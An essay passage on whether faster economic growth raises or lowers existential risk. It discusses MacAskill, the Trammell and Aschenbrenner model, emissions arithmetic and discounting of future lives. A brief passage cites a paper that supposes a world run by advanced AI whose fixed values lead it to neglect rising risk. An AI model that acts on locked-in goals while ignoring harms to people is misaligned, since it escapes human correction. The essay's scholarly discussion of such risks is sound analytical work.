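MacAskill has a separate reason to cut emissions, which is to save coal for survivors of a collapse. The first industrial revolution depended on coal near the surface, and people have already dug up most of it. Survivors could make charcoal from wood, as Brazil's steelmakers do, but might struggle to develop efficient engines with it. The remaining shallow deposits may be enough to industrialise once more. Clover (2022), in *William MacAskill*, notes that many readers would find this an absurd or abstract reason to decarbonise, though they would support the policy. Even on MacAskill's terms, the kind of growth matters, because a boom powered by shallow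 coal would shorten humanity's time at a dangerous level of technology but make any collapse harder to recover from.

### Does the argument work for climate change?

In the model, risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology. Warming, however, depends on total emissions. A faster-growing economy may get through its fossil-fuel years sooner, but it burns more fuel in each of them.

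Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year and carbon intensity falls by 6% a year, much faster than it does now. Emissions would then fall by about 4% a year, and total future emissions would be roughly this year's 43.3 billion tonnes divided by 4%. The table shows what happens if growth rises to 3%.

| Growth | Yearly fall in carbon intensity | Total future CO2 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
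| 2% | 6% | 1,080 |
| 3% | 6% | 1,440 |
| 3% | 6.3% | 1,310 |
| 3% | 7% | 1,080 |
| 3% | 7.5% | 960 |

Faster growth lowers total emissions only if each extra point of growth speeds up decoupling by more than a point. York's finding that emissions per person rose by 0.73% for each 1% rise in income implies that an extra point speeds it up by only about 0.3 points. At that rate, the extra point of growth adds about 230 billion tonnes of CO2, or 0.1°C of warming. York's data come from decades when fossil fuels dominated, and cheap solar power may have strengthened growth's effect on decoupling, but nobody has shown that the effect is now greater than one for one.

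The idea that richer societies spend more on safety also applies only partly. The model has a single planner who gets the full benefit of every precaution. A country that cuts its own emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so getting richer does not by itself make it cut enough.

Growth helps people live with warming and perhaps reverse it. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about seven times larger in a century. At $100 a tonne, removing enough CO2 to undo 0.1°C of warming would cost a fifth of the world's annual output today, but about 3% then. But no amount of money would bring back extinct species, or quickly rebuild an ice sheet that had passed its tipping point.

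### A pause in consumption is not stagnation

Advocates of degrowth want rich countries to consume less, which is different from ending technological progress everywhere. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects that MacAskill applies the word "stagnation" to any society without economic growth.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, consumption is technology multiplied by the share that people consume. A society can therefore hold its consumption steady as technology advances and put all the gains into safety, which lowers risk under the model's assumptions. A society that produces less without spending more on safety does not get this benefit.

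Research can also continue without rising consumption. In *Will MacAskill*, an interview with Patel, MacAskill describes a simple model in which progress depends on the number of people multiplied by the share who do research. A rich country that made fewer SUVs could employ more scientists. But it might employ fewer, because a shrinking economy strained public finances in the models of France and Sweden.

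A pause in rich countries probably would not stop progress worldwide for good either. MacAskill tells Patel that if thousands of societies stopped growing and one continued, that one would eventually make up the whole economy. A pause would more likely shift technological leadership to countries that kept growing.

Ending growth in rich countries in 2027 would avoid about 0.02°C of warming by 2050. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, halting all technological progress in every country for ten years would lower the chance of long-run survival by about 0.65 percentage points. That is several times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change this century, but pausing only consumption growth in rich countries would lower the chance of survival by a fraction of that amount, and not at all if research continued. Both effects are too small to make existential risk a strong reason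 to favour or oppose such a pause.

### The risks that growth brings

Growth could still make the world more dangerous. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that a plausible increase in economic growth would make RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, 35% more likely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an extinction risk that rises with consumption, even if each doubling adds only a small, fixed amount. It also considers a world run by advanced AI whose values people fixed before anyone noticed that consumption was adding to the risk, so the AI might do too little about it.

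Ord is more worried about new technologies than about total output. AI is speeding up biology and could help people with little training make dangerous germs. Companies racing to build more capable AI may cut corners on safety. In *Summary*, a commentary on the growth model, Harris (2023) reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the model ties risk to consumption, although technology drives the worst risks. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

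Rivalry between countries is harder to fit into the model. Governments that fear conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich they are, according to comments on an early draft in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Wealth makes safety more affordable but also funds arms races. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result holds only if safety measures keep pace with technology, and that bad policy can reverse it. In one of their examples, safety improves at a fixed speed while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

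*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises another objection, that speeding towards a very high peak of risk may not be worthwhile. In the model, the height of the peak doesn't matter, because humanity has to cross it anyway and is safer crossing it quickly. But delay helps if people use the time to prepare, for example by agreeing on rules for laboratories that handle deadly germs.

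Reducing most of these dangers requires controls on particular technologies. If a rich country flew less and ate less beef, that would not slow an arms race or a risky experiment. MacAskill suggests judging governments by forecasts of catastrophe as well as by GDP, so that they do not pursue growth while neglecting the risk of rare disasters.

### How much should future people count?

The case for worrying about tiny risks of extinction depends on how much future people matter. If the population stayed at about 10 billion for another 500 million years, some 50 quadrillion people would live. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all those later lives. MacAskill defends longtermism,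 the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

Some people don't think it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that longtermism does not depend on thinking so, because there will probably be many future people in any case, and present choices could affect whether they live in a flourishing society or a permanent dictatorship.

Others give welfare less weight the further in the future it comes. The American judge Richard Posner proposed discounting it by about 2% a year. At that rate, a life saved a century from now counts for about a seventh of a life saved today, and one saved in 300 years for less than a three-hundredth. The melting of Greenland's ice over thousands of years would then hardly matter, though with no discount it would be a great harm even if it did not end civilisation.

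Discounting future harms only because they are distant in time is hard to justify, since someone who drowns in 2300 suffers as much as someone who drowns in 2030. Uncertainty is a better reason for caution about the far future. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu dispute two of MacAskill's arguments for optimism about improving the far future. MacAskill himself worries that people in 2100 may think today's priorities badly mistaken, because moral and scientific ideas have changed so much in a few centuries.

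Caring about the far future is not in itself a reason to want faster growth. At 2% a year, the world would be 10^86 times richer in 10,000 years, a factor greater than the number of atoms within reach, so growth must eventually level off. MacAskill concludes that faster growth mostly means reaching the same plateau sooner. Growth could still affect the long-run future by changing our chance of reaching it, but so could a change in values. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, halving the rate at which people discount the future affects safety roughly as much as doubling the level of technology, which takes 35 years at 2% growth.
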